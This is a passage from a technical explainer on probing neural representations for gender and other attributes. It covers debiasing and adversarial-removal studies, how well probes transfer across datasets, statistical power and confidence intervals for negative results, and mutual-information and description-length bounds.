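A trained probe may still be able to detect gender after the component along the unit vector **g** is subtracted from each word vector. Let **δ** be the difference between the average vector of words associated with women and the average vector of words associated with men. After the subtraction, this difference is **δ** − (**δ**·**g**)**g**, which is zero only if **δ** lies along **g**. For example, if **g** = (1, 0) and **δ** = (3, 4), the remaining difference is (0, 4), which is 80% as long as the original.

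In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remained in real vectors. They also tested a method by Zhao and colleagues, which trains new word vectors so that most of the gender information is in the last coordinate, which users can then drop. In both cases, Gonen and Goldberg labelled words as female or male by their position along the gender direction in ordinary vectors.

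They first took the 500 most female and the 500 most male words and had a clustering program divide them into two groups without the labels. Then they took the 5,000 words most strongly associated with either gender, trained a classifier with a curved boundary on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be 50% accurate in both tests.

| Test | Bolukbasi: before | Bolukbasi: after | Zhao: ordinary vectors | Zhao: new vectors |
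|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg explain that the methods change a word's relation to "he" and "she" but largely preserve its relation to other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to the explicitly female words but is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". After Bolukbasi's method, the share of male-associated words among a word's nearest neighbours still correlated with the word's original gender association at 0.686, compared with 0.741 before.

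These words are extreme cases. The most female ones include "bra" and "petite", and the most male ones include "rookie" and "training camp". The clusters may therefore reflect topics that correlate with gender, such as clothing and sport, and words with weaker associations are probably harder to classify. Still, someone who relied on the read-out along **g** would wrongly conclude that the vectors contained no gender associations.

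The *Friends* study used a similar read-out, so its character embeddings could also differ by gender in a direction other than the one between "woman" and "man". A clustering test like Gonen and Goldberg's would be easy to run on the 93 characters and wouldn't require fitting a probe. But if gender is one of many differences between the characters, the clusters might reflect another, such as how often each character speaks.

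### A probe that loses during training

Another way to remove gender is to train a network against a probe. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, examined this method on tweets. For gender and age they used tweets by 436 people, with equal numbers of examples in each class. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A recurrent network, the encoder, turns each tweet into a vector. A classifier predicts from this vector whether the original tweet mentioned another user, after the researchers have deleted the user's name.
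2. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the author's gender from the same vector. Its error signal reaches the encoder with the sign reversed, so each update that would help the adversary instead changes the encoder to make the adversary less accurate.
3. When training ends, the researchers freeze the encoder.
4. They train a new classifier to predict gender from the frozen encoder's vectors. It has the same architecture as the adversary and uses the same tweets.

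By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to 50% for every attribute, so it had failed if we treat it as a probe. The new classifiers were more accurate.

| Main task | Attribute | Network trained to predict the attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
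| Mentions | age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |
| Mentions | race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Sentiment | race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |

For gender, adversarial training reduced the new classifier's advantage over chance only from 10.1 to 8.5 points, although the adversary's own score suggested that no gender information was left. A program assigned the race labels using each author's location and choice of words, so the race results partly measure how well a classifier recognises a dialect.

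The adversary was at a disadvantage because the encoder kept changing. An encoder can make the adversary's current weights useless without discarding the information, for example by swapping the sides of the adversary's decision boundary on which women and men lie. By the time the adversary learns the new arrangement, the encoder may have changed again. A new classifier is trained on an encoder that no longer changes. Elazar and Goldberg didn't test this explanation directly, but they found that tweets for which the new classifiers consistently predicted the writer's race correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers disagreed. Rare words may have appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide the information they carry about race.

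Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg gave the adversary up to 8,000 hidden units, increased its influence on the encoder and used several adversaries at once. The best result for gender, with five adversaries, still let a new classifier reach 54.1% accuracy. When they increased the adversary's influence too far, the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

Probes are best trained from scratch on a frozen network until their scores stop improving. Several random starting points also help, because a probe with a hidden layer can get stuck in a poor solution.

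### Changed conditions

A year later, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the new classifiers on other texts. After adversarial training, accuracy for gender was 53.7% on tweets from the original collection by authors who were not in the training data. It was 52.6% and 50.7% on two other collections of tweets, and between 48.3% and 50.0% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media.

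Classifiers for encoders trained without an adversary did no better on these five collections, scoring 50.3% to 51.6%. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the original classifiers had relied on patterns specific to one sample of tweets, and that the 2018 study had not properly shown that the encoder was biased. They also asked 28 people to guess the writer's gender for the tweets that the classifiers had labelled correctly with the most confidence. The ratings for tweets by women and by men did not differ significantly.

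But Barrett and colleagues did not train new classifiers on the other collections, so their results show only that a particular classifier didn't transfer. The encoder's vectors for blogs or reviews may still contain readable gender information, because a network can encode an attribute along different directions in different kinds of text.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives an example with probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was tested on HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers. Its AUCs were between 0.18 and 0.47, below the chance level of 0.5. A probe trained on HaluEval itself had an AUC of 0.99. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with an absolute cosine of 0.08.

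An AUC of 0.18 still indicates information, because reversing the probe's predictions would give 0.82. The probe may have reached 0.99 by picking up a superficial difference between HaluEval's correct and invented answers. Either way, the transfer failed because of the probe's direction, not because the vectors lacked readable information.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern with probes for a model's uncertainty. The probes did worse on datasets they weren't trained on, especially those with long answers, even though probes trained and tested on each dataset separately did well.

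Training a probe on a wider range of text can help it transfer to new datasets, but doesn't always. When *The Confidence Manifold* trained its probe on three datasets together and tested it on a fourth, scores for Qwen2-7B rose by 31 points on one dataset and 28 on another. For the much older GPT-2, the average AUC on new datasets rose only from 0.500 to 0.503, although the probe reached 0.732 on the kind of data it was trained on.

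Gender probes can fail to transfer between words as well as between datasets. *GRADIEND* (2025) learned a gender feature from sentences containing "he" or "she", using the model's gradients (the signals used to update its weights) rather than its hidden vectors. The feature also separated "he" from "she" in a new dataset. The separation was weaker for other gendered words in GPT-2 and Llama, and in RoBERTa the feature appeared to be specific to the two pronouns. Someone who learned a feature from pronouns and tested it only on words like "mother" and "father" might wrongly conclude that RoBERTa doesn't encode the gender of those words.

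A researcher can train a new probe on the new data, but its score can also fall because the data contain less information. *How High Is 0.6?* describes a synthetic prediction task in which probes for two hidden quantities each had an R² of 0.64. When the data changed, the scores fell to 0.40 and 0.34. These scores alone don't show whether the representation got worse or the data became less informative. For gender, the researcher could train a separate classifier on the words of the new texts to see how well they predict the author's gender. If that classifier also fails on hotel reviews, a weak probe on the same reviews is no evidence that the network discards gender.

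### Trying until something works

All these cases give a researcher whose probe has failed a reason to try another layer, another token, a larger probe or different labels. With enough attempts, one may succeed by luck. Suppose the vectors contain no information about gender and the test set has 50 women and 50 men. A probe that guesses at random gets at least 59 of the 100 right about 4.4% of the time. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such score is 60%.

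Twenty attempts is a small number, since a model with 32 layers, three choices of token and two kinds of probe gives 192 combinations even with one set of labels. Neighbouring layers give similar results on the same people, so the attempts aren't independent and the true risk is lower than this calculation suggests. But the best of 192 scores is still likely to be too high.

Larger probes can memorise the training examples, which control tasks measure, and they can also carry out computations that the network doesn't. In the example with two signs, the vector contains the character's gender, but the network may never multiply the two numbers. If a probe multiplies them, its success might be wrongly attributed to the network. Li and colleagues addressed this risk by probing the network with random weights. If their probe had been working out the board by itself from traces of the moves, it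 could have done so there as well, but its error stayed at about 25%.

The relabelling in Othello is convincing because it has support that most second attempts lack. The rules of the game explain why a network would distinguish "mine" from "yours", the same labels work for squares across the board, and changing the vectors along the new directions changed the predicted moves as expected. If a researcher tries 20 ways of redefining gender and one of them gives 59% accuracy, that result may have no such support.

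To allow for the search, the researcher can choose the token, probe and labels on a separate set of people, as with the layer, and then run the chosen combination on the test set only once. If there are too few people for that, the researcher can repeat the entire search a hundred times or more, shuffling the genders among the people each time and recording the best score. The real best score is convincing only if it exceeds nearly all of the best scores from the shuffled data. Comparing it with 50% isn't enough, because the best of 192 combinations will usually beat 50% even when there is nothing to find.

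## How much data does a negative result need?

Comparing a probe's score with scores from shuffled labels guards against mistaking luck for success. A small test set can also hide a real success. A probe that would classify 60% of all people correctly will get only about half right in some small samples, and a researcher who tests one of those samples will report that the probe failed.

### "Not significant" and "at chance"

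Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Suppose a researcher tests a gender probe on 93 people. Random guessing would get 55 or more of them right just under 5% of the time, so 55 correct answers (59%) is significantly above chance. A probe that would classify 60% of all such people correctly gets at least 55 right in 61% of samples, so the researcher misses a real effect in the other 39%.

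| True accuracy | Power with 93 people | Power with 400 people |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 24% | 64% |
| 60% | 61% | 99% |
| 65% | 90% | over 99% |

A probe that gets 49 of 93 people right (53%) is not significantly above chance, but its true accuracy may still be higher than chance. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% would get 49 or fewer right about 9% of the time.

Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of all people prefer one to the other. A survey of 100 people has more than 80% power to detect the preference, but a survey of 25 has only about 30%.

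Low power also exaggerates the effects that do reach significance. With 25 people, a two-sided test shows a significant preference for the better system only if at least 18 of them (72%) prefer it, so every such result overstates the true 65%. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) similarly found that studies predicting mental states or diagnoses from brain images tended to report lower accuracy when their samples were larger. Selective publication could explain this, but larger samples are also often more varied, which makes prediction harder.

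These calculations depend on the number of people, not the number of vectors. A test set with two sentences for each of 400 people has 800 vectors, but if the probe nearly always gives both of a person's vectors the same answer, the second vector adds almost no information, so the researcher should use 400 as the sample size.

### What the scores for 93 characters exclude

A confidence interval shows which true accuracies are compatible with a score. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent cases, the 95% interval is approximately

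*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 2019 paper leaves unclear whether its gender scores are accuracies. If they are, EntNet's 0.61 with "woman" and "man" has an interval of about 0.51 to 0.71, and EntLib's 0.55 has an interval of about 0.45 to 0.65. With "she" and "he", the intervals are about 0.46 to 0.66 for EntNet and 0.48 to 0.68 for EntLib.

EntNet's interval just excludes 0.50, so its score would be significant if Aina and colleagues had tested only one speaker setting. But they chose the best of four, and the best of four independent rounds of guessing would get at least 57 of 93 characters right about 7% of the time, compared with 2% for a single round. The lower limit is therefore unreliable as evidence that the embeddings encode gender, and the upper limit is, if anything, too high.

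The upper limits on accuracy can be converted into upper limits on the gap between the genders in the embeddings. Suppose that the characters' positions along the line between "woman" and "man" are normally distributed within each gender, that the two means are *s* standard deviations apart, and that the read-out's cut-off lies midway between them. The read-out is then right with probability Φ(*s*/2). An accuracy of 0.71 corresponds to a gap of 1.1 standard deviations, and 0.65 to a gap of about 0.8. Chen and colleagues reported 94% accuracy for the gender of a chatbot's users, which would correspond to a gap of 3.1, far outside both intervals.

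The scores therefore rule out a strong encoding of gender along this line, unless the cut-off is in the wrong place. A gap of half a standard deviation would still be consistent with the scores of both models, and gender could be encoded along other directions. Testing more characters would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't show whether the cut-off is misplaced or whether another direction encodes gender.

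### Enough people to train on

A trained probe also needs enough training data. The size of the test set determines how precisely we know the probe's accuracy, but the size of the training set affects the accuracy itself. Take the simple probe considered earlier for the *Friends* embeddings, which uses the difference between the average vectors of women and men. If the vectors have *d* coordinates and vary equally in all directions, and the probe has *n* training people, half of them women, its accuracy is approximately

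Φ(*s*² / (2√(*s*² + 4*d*/*n*)))

The term 4*d*/*n* comes from errors in estimating the two averages. It vanishes as *n* grows, which leaves Φ(*s*/2), the best possible accuracy. With *s* = 1, that is 69%. For vectors of 768 numbers, as in the smaller BERT, the formula gives an accuracy of 55% with 200 people in the training set, 62% with 1,600 and 68% with 16,000.

This matters for negative results because the confidence interval applies only to the probe that was trained. Suppose a researcher trains this probe on 1,600 people, tests it on 400 and gets 62%. The interval is 57% to 67%, but a better-trained probe could reach 69% on the same vectors. Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the formula is only a rough guide. The researcher can check whether more data would help by refitting the probe on half the training people. If the score drops noticeably, training on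 more than 1,600 people would probably raise it above 62%.

### Texts that don't mention gender

More data can't help if the texts contain no information about gender. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026), a preprint about probes for social bias, calculates how far such texts lower the best possible AUC. Its central quantity is the marked fraction, *a*, the share of texts that carry any gender cue. The calculation assumes that the vectors of marked texts form two clusters *s* standard deviations apart, that the vectors of unmarked texts lie midway between the clusters, and that the labels of unmarked texts are unrelated to their vectors.

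The AUC is the chance that the probe puts two texts from different classes in the right order, and that chance depends on whether neither, one or both of the texts are marked.

| Texts in the pair | Probability of such a pair | Probability of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Both marked | *a*² | Φ(*s*/√2) |
| One marked | 2*a*(1 − *a*) | Φ(*s*/(2√2)) |
| Neither marked | (1 − *a*)² | 1/2 |

Multiplying the two probabilities in each row and adding the results gives the best possible AUC:

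AUC = *a*² Φ(*s*/√2) + 2*a*(1 − *a*) Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − *a*)²/2

When the clusters are far apart, the probe orders a pair correctly whenever at least one text is marked. Both values of Φ are then close to 1, and the formula simplifies to

AUC = 1/2 + *a*(2 − *a*)/2

If 30% of the texts are marked, this is 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.7/2 = 0.755. Hai and Li prove that, under their assumptions, no probe can do better.

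Hai and Li tested the formula on six models (BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2) and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differ only in a marker such as "man" or "woman", following patterns like "The man works as a teacher". Linear probes on these pairs had an AUC of 1.000 for every model and attribute. They then built sets of 300 sentences in which 90 had a marker and the other 210 had a neutral word, "person" or "individual". On these sets the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. They attribute the shortfall from 0.755 to the limited number of training sentences.

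The scores dropped because Hai and Li gave the 210 unmarked sentences random labels, which no model could have predicted. Someone who recognised the gender in every marked sentence and guessed the rest would also have an AUC of 0.755. The models' vectors for the marked sentences were the same in both tests, so the drop reflects what the texts contain and is not evidence about what the models encode.

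Hai and Li write that a weak score could mean either that the model is unbiased or that the test has too little power. Neither explanation applied in this experiment, since the models encoded the markers almost perfectly and the probes scored significantly above chance in all 24 combinations. A researcher who can tell which texts are marked can avoid the problem by scoring those texts separately.

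### The smallest detectable AUC

How far an AUC has to rise above 0.5 depends on its standard error under chance, the typical distance from 0.5 when the scores are unrelated to the labels. With *n*₁ test texts in one class and *n*₂ in the other, it is

√((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12 *n*₁*n*₂))

For 50 texts in each class, this gives √(101/30,000) = 0.058. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an AUC is significant if it exceeds 0.5 by 1.645 standard errors. For 80% power, the true AUC has to exceed 0.5 by about 2.49 standard errors, so that the measured AUC can fall somewhat below the true one and still be significant.

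The formula assumes a fixed probe and a separate test set. With cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into, say, five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. Every text is therefore used for both training and testing, and the scores are no longer independent of the labels. Hai and Li measured the effect by running their whole procedure on pure noise. The AUC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the formula predicts, and a test meant to give 5% false positives gave 7% to 11%. They therefore multiplied the standard error by 1.4, which lowered the false positive rate to between 2% and 4%.

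| Balanced texts scored | Standard error | Significant from | Detectable with 80% power | Marked fraction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, separate test set | 0.058 | 0.595 | 0.644 | 16% |
| 300, separate test set | 0.033 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 9% |
| 100, cross-validation | 0.081 | 0.634 | 0.702 | 23% |
| 300, cross-validation | 0.047 | 0.577 | 0.616 | 12% |

The last column applies the simple formula for well-separated classes. If fewer than 23 of 100 texts mention gender, cross-validation has less than 80% power even for a model that encodes every mention perfectly.

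Hai and Li suggest using a single held-out test set instead, since the standard error is then exact. This only makes sense when there are many texts. Holding out a fifth of 300 texts leaves 60 for testing and gives a standard error of 0.075, while cross-validation on all 300 gives 0.047 even after the correction.

Other ways of calculating the error can be much worse. When Hai and Li repeated cross-validation with five random divisions and treated the results as independent, which they aren't, at least 22% of the tests on noise were significant. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars based on the spread of scores across the parts were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. With 100 brain images, he found that cross-validated accuracy was often off by 10 points in either direction, compared with 7 points for the equivalent coin tosses.

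### When the cases are occupations

The "neutral" sentences in Hai and Li's experiment carried gender associations. For 160 of them, which described people in 16 occupations, Hai and Li replaced the random labels with labels for whether men or women dominate the occupation. Probes trained only on the marked sentences ranked the 160 neutral sentences with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. Probes trained on the neutral sentences reached an AUC of 1.000 in every model.

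The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Hai and Li kept each combination of occupation and sentence frame in one part of the data, but the same occupations appeared in both the training and test data, in different frames. A probe could therefore memorise which of the 16 occupations were labelled female, and it would probably have scored just as well with arbitrary labels.

The probes trained on marked sentences couldn't do this, so their scores are better evidence of a stereotype. But Hai and Li calculated the scores' significance from 160 sentences, which cover only nine male-dominated and seven female-dominated occupations. If the sentences about an occupation all get similar scores, the standard error is about √(17/(12 × 9 × 7)) = 0.15, and only an AUC above roughly 0.75 is significant. The scores for Qwen (0.87) and BERT (0.82) are above this threshold, but the lowest score,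 0.69, is not.

These associations also limit the use of the formula on ordinary text, where labels aren't random. When Hai and Li made the labels of unmarked sentences agree with the occupation's stereotype three quarters of the time, the AUC stayed at 0.64 to 0.69 even with very few marked sentences. A text that never mentions gender may still help predict it, so counting the marked texts can understate how well a probe could do.

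### More flexible probes need more data

With only a few hundred texts, trying a nonlinear probe after a linear one has failed often gives worse results. Hai and Li compared three kinds of probe in 72 settings with 300 texts each.

| Probe | Median difference in AUC from the linear probe | Settings significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | 69 of 72 |
| One hidden layer | −0.015 | 53 of 72 |
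| Curved boundary (a support vector machine) | −0.068 | 46 of 72 |

The hidden-layer probe beat the linear one by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and the support vector machine never did. The linear probes already read the markers perfectly in the paired sentences, so a nonlinear probe had little room to improve on them here. The experiment does show that a nonlinear probe can miss information that a linear probe finds, so if both fail on 300 texts, the nonlinear probe's failure adds little evidence to the linear probe's. Nonlinear probes could still be useful where the encoding is nonlinear.

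### Comparing two probes

Some negative results compare two probes. In the invented case from earlier, a probe on the spelling of first names is 85% accurate and a probe on a model's vectors is 86% accurate. The usual test for such a difference, McNemar's test, uses only the people whom exactly one probe classifies correctly. If they make up 10% of the people, detecting the one-point difference with 80% power requires about 7,800 test people. With 400, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 4.4 points or more.

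Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured the power of such comparisons by repeatedly drawing samples from a large test set and counting how often McNemar's test was significant. In one case, they compared how well BERT and averaged GloVe word vectors (which are fixed, like those of word2vec) could be used to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. A test set of 1,024 sentences had too little power to show that BERT was better, but 4,096 sentences were enough.

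They also propose a way to estimate how many training examples a study needs. The researcher measures the difference in accuracy between the two probes in a small pilot, then uses a bound from learning theory to find how many examples keep each probe's accuracy within half that difference of the best possible. The bound holds in the worst case, so the estimates are safe but large. For BERT and GloVe, 16,384 training sentences were enough in practice, while the method's estimates ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million, depending on the pilot.

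Zhu and colleagues compared a linear probe with a hidden-layer probe on recognising sentences with two words swapped. They found no reliable difference even with 16,384 test sentences, and concluded that the comparison "collapses", meaning that there is no difference for more data to reveal. This confuses "not significant" with "equal". A confidence interval would have shown how large the difference could still be.

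### How to report a negative result

Hai and Li recommend choosing the smallest effect of interest beforehand and calculating how many texts are needed to detect it. If there are fewer texts than that, the report should call the test underpowered. If there are enough and the result isn't significant, Hai and Li call it a powered null and take this to mean that no linear signal of that size exists.

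Reporting a test's power is much better than reporting only that a probe failed, but a null result can still be compatible with the effect the test had the power to detect. With a separate test set of 300 texts, the smallest AUC detectable with 80% power is 0.583. Suppose the probe scores 0.55, just short of significance. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.55 + 1.645 × 0.033 = 0.605, so a true AUC of 0.583 is still quite possible.

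A stricter rule is to report a negative result only if the upper confidence limit lies below the smallest effect that matters. If the probe really is at chance and the baseline is 50%, an 80% chance of meeting this rule requires about 1.55/*m*² test people, where *m* is the smallest gain in accuracy that matters. That is 155 people for a gain of 10 points, about 620 for 5 points and about 3,900 for 2 points.

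The researcher has to fix *m* before seeing the score, since otherwise they could always choose a value just above the upper limit. Card and colleagues advise against calculating the power from the observed score. The result adds little to knowing whether the test was significant. For example, a score exactly at the significance threshold always gives a power of about 50%.

The choice of *m* depends on the question. For names, one reference point is the 66% to 77% accuracy that An and colleagues obtained from the vectors of first names alone. Suppose Aina and colleagues had decided in advance that a read-out would matter if it classified two thirds of the characters correctly. If the scores are accuracies, EntLib's 0.55 has a one-sided upper limit of 0.63, which is below two thirds, so they could have reported a negative result for this read-out. EntNet's 0.61 has an upper limit of 0.69,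 so they should have reported that 93 characters were too few to decide.

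## Can a failed probe prove that the information is absent?

With enough people in the test set, a researcher can show that a particular probe is at most a few percentage points more accurate than guessing. That doesn't settle whether the vectors contain information about gender, because another probe might do better. Mutual information is the usual measure of what a vector contains, regardless of how one reads it, and is the number of bits by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the attribute.

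### A lower bound but no upper bound

The uncertainty about an attribute T is its entropy, H(T). If half of the people are women, H(T) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. H(T|R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector R. The mutual information is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Calculating H(T|R) would require the true probability that a person with a given vector is a woman, which nobody knows. A probe provides an estimate of this probability. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

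cross-entropy = H(T|R) + estimation error

The estimation error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is zero if they match and can never be negative, so the cross-entropy is at least as large as H(T|R). It follows that

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

Suppose the two genders are equally common and the probe has a cross-entropy of 0.98 bits, as it would if it were 58% confident in every answer and right 58% of the time. The vectors then contain at least 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 bits of information about gender. They can't contain more than 1 bit, because that is the entropy of gender when the two are equally common. The true value could be anywhere between 0.02 and 1 bit, since the probe's result doesn't lower the upper limit.

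A probe that fails completely has a cross-entropy of 1 bit or more, which gives a lower bound of zero on the information about gender in the vectors. In the earlier example where gender is the product of two signs, logistic regression has a cross-entropy of exactly 1 bit, although the vectors contain the full bit of information about gender.

The bound can even be negative. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident. Its confident mistakes raise its cross-entropy to 1.34 bits, which makes the bound −0.34. If it gave the same answers with 80% confidence, the cross-entropy would fall to 0.72 bits and the bound would rise to 0.28. A researcher who sees a high cross-entropy should therefore check whether the probe is overconfident before calling it a failure.

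Strong probes can also miss a noticeable amount of information. The same paper compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the fixed vectors, since one can work out the word from its BERT vector. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 probes and kept the best. In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.36, so the BERT probe missed at least 0.13 bits. BERT did slightly worse than fastText in six of the eleven languages. The paper advises researchers to use whichever probe scores best, however complex, because a lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound.

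### Representations that preserve the text

Absence is even harder to prove if the text can be recovered from BERT's vectors, because the vectors then contain at least as much information about an attribute as the text does. They can't contain more, because BERT computes them from the text, and processing data can't add information about anything outside the data (the data-processing inequality). The paper assumes that different sentences always produce different vectors, in which case BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentences.

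Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this assumption for transformers that read from left to right. Their proof has three steps:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a very smooth function of the network's weights. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only for a vanishingly small set of weights, which a random draw hits with probability zero.
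2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors.
3. Gradient descent, the usual training method, can't move randomly initialized weights into the exceptional set.

So two different prompts almost surely have different last-token vectors. This guarantee can fail if two tokens have identical embeddings or if the numbers are rounded coarsely, and computers always do some rounding. But Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

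If a sentence calls Nora "she", the vector at its end therefore still contains that word in principle, even if a probe can't find it. But the theorem also covers networks with random weights, so it tells us nothing about what a model has learned. It also doesn't mean that the text is easy to recover from the vector. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt by trying out tokens one position at a time, which requires the vectors at every position. They leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that there is only one correct answer, but it is difficult to compute.

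Mutual information also counts everything that a reader with unlimited background knowledge could infer. The name "Evelyn Waugh" contains the full bit about gender for anyone who knows who he was. By this measure, a model never trained on anything about Waugh has as much information about his gender as one trained on his biography, provided both preserve the name. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song et al., 2020) objects to mutual information partly for this reason. Mutual information always ranks the raw input at least as high as any representation computed from it, and it ignores how much data and computation a reader would need.

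### Random vectors for entities

The argument is even simpler for entity embeddings. If the 93 *Friends* characters from the gender test all have different vectors, each vector identifies one character, and each character has one gender in the data. The mutual information between vector and gender is then the full entropy of gender, or about 1 bit if about half the characters are women. This would be true even if the vectors were random, or just the numbers 1 to 93.

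However, using this information requires a list of which vector belongs to which character and what each character's gender is. Suppose a researcher has random vectors for all 93 characters but knows the genders of only 74. A rule learned from those 74 can't be expected to do better than guessing on the other 19, because the random numbers are unrelated to gender.

The amount of information depends on what the reader already knows. A random vector gives 1 bit to someone who knows the whole table and nothing to someone who doesn't. A more useful question is therefore whether a rule learned on some entities also works for others, which a probe tests when the researcher holds out entities.

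*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* similarly points out that a probe on random word vectors would have to see every word in the vocabulary during training. The paper also tested vectors that initially only identified the word. After training on about 1.2 million Czech words, the probe left 0.35 of 3.33 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech. With only about 3,000 Marathi words, it left 1.49 of 3.17 bits. The languages differ in other ways too, but a small training set leaves many test words the probe has never seen.

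### Information that a family of probes can use

One way to make absence provable is to limit the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin by choosing a family of probes, such as all logistic regressions. The family has to include probes that ignore the vector. The usable information is

(lowest cross-entropy in the family without the vector) − (lowest cross-entropy with it)

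Usable information equals mutual information if the probe family contains every possible function, but it can be much lower for smaller families. In the example with two signs, the usable information is 0 bits for logistic regression and 1 bit for probes with a hidden layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but little usable information.

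Computation can increase usable information, but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The message contains the same information before and after decryption, but a reader who can't break the code can use it only afterwards. The falling error of the linear probes in ResNet-50 is a similar effect.

A failed probe can now give an upper bound on usable information. If the best logistic regression has a cross-entropy of 0.98 bits on balanced labels, the usable information for logistic regression is 0.02 bits. The researcher still has to show that the trained probe is close to the best one. Xu and colleagues prove that the usable information in a sample is probably close to the population value, with a margin of error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* for *N* examples.

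Their guarantee is too loose to certify a probe's failure in most studies, however. The margin has two terms, one of which depends on the complexity of the family. The other term alone is 0.53 bits at 90% confidence with 1,600 people and probabilities limited to between 5% and 95%, while the whole attribute has only 1 bit. Lowering this term to 0.02 bits would take about 1.1 million people. The formula covers the worst case, so actual errors are usually much smaller.

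Choosing the family of probes is also difficult. Xu and colleagues warn that a family that is too simple can miss the relationship, while one that is too complex can overfit. If the goal is to measure what the rest of the network can extract, neither linear probes nor small hidden-layer probes match that exactly.

Limiting the family of probes doesn't solve the problem of random vectors either. A linear probe can fit any labelling of the 93 *Friends* characters, so if these characters were the whole population, even random embeddings would have a full bit of usable information for linear probes. The definition assumes that someone has already found the best probe, and doesn't count the labelled characters needed to find it.

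### Counting the cost of learning

Description length does take this cost into account. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* imagines a sender and a receiver who both have everyone's vectors, while only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. The paper's simpler method, online coding, works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, a training procedure, its random seeds and a division of the people into blocks.
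2. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, at 1 bit per label for two equally likely classes.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, so the sender never has to transmit the probe itself.
4. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *q* costs −log₂ *q* bits, so good predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive.
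5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has all the labels, then add up the bits.

Here is an invented example with one vector for each of 1,600 people.

| People in the block | People used to train the probe | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.60 | 240 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.50 | 400 |
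| Total | | | 980 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 1,600 bits, so the compression is 1,600/980 = 1.6. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used the same measure and reported a compression of about 23 for gender in biographies. With random vectors, the expected code length is at least 1 bit per label in every block, because each block contains new people.

The paper tested description length on ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. A probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% accurate on the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task. Description length was shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits), although accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. The real tags took fewer bits because the probe could learn their patterns from relatively few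 words, whereas it had to memorise a random tag for each word. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was always shorter for the real ones.

However, a long description doesn't prove that information is absent. The paper notes that the expected saving in bits can't exceed the mutual information, so it is another lower bound on that quantity. With the wrong kind of probe, the saving can be zero even when the vectors contain the whole attribute.

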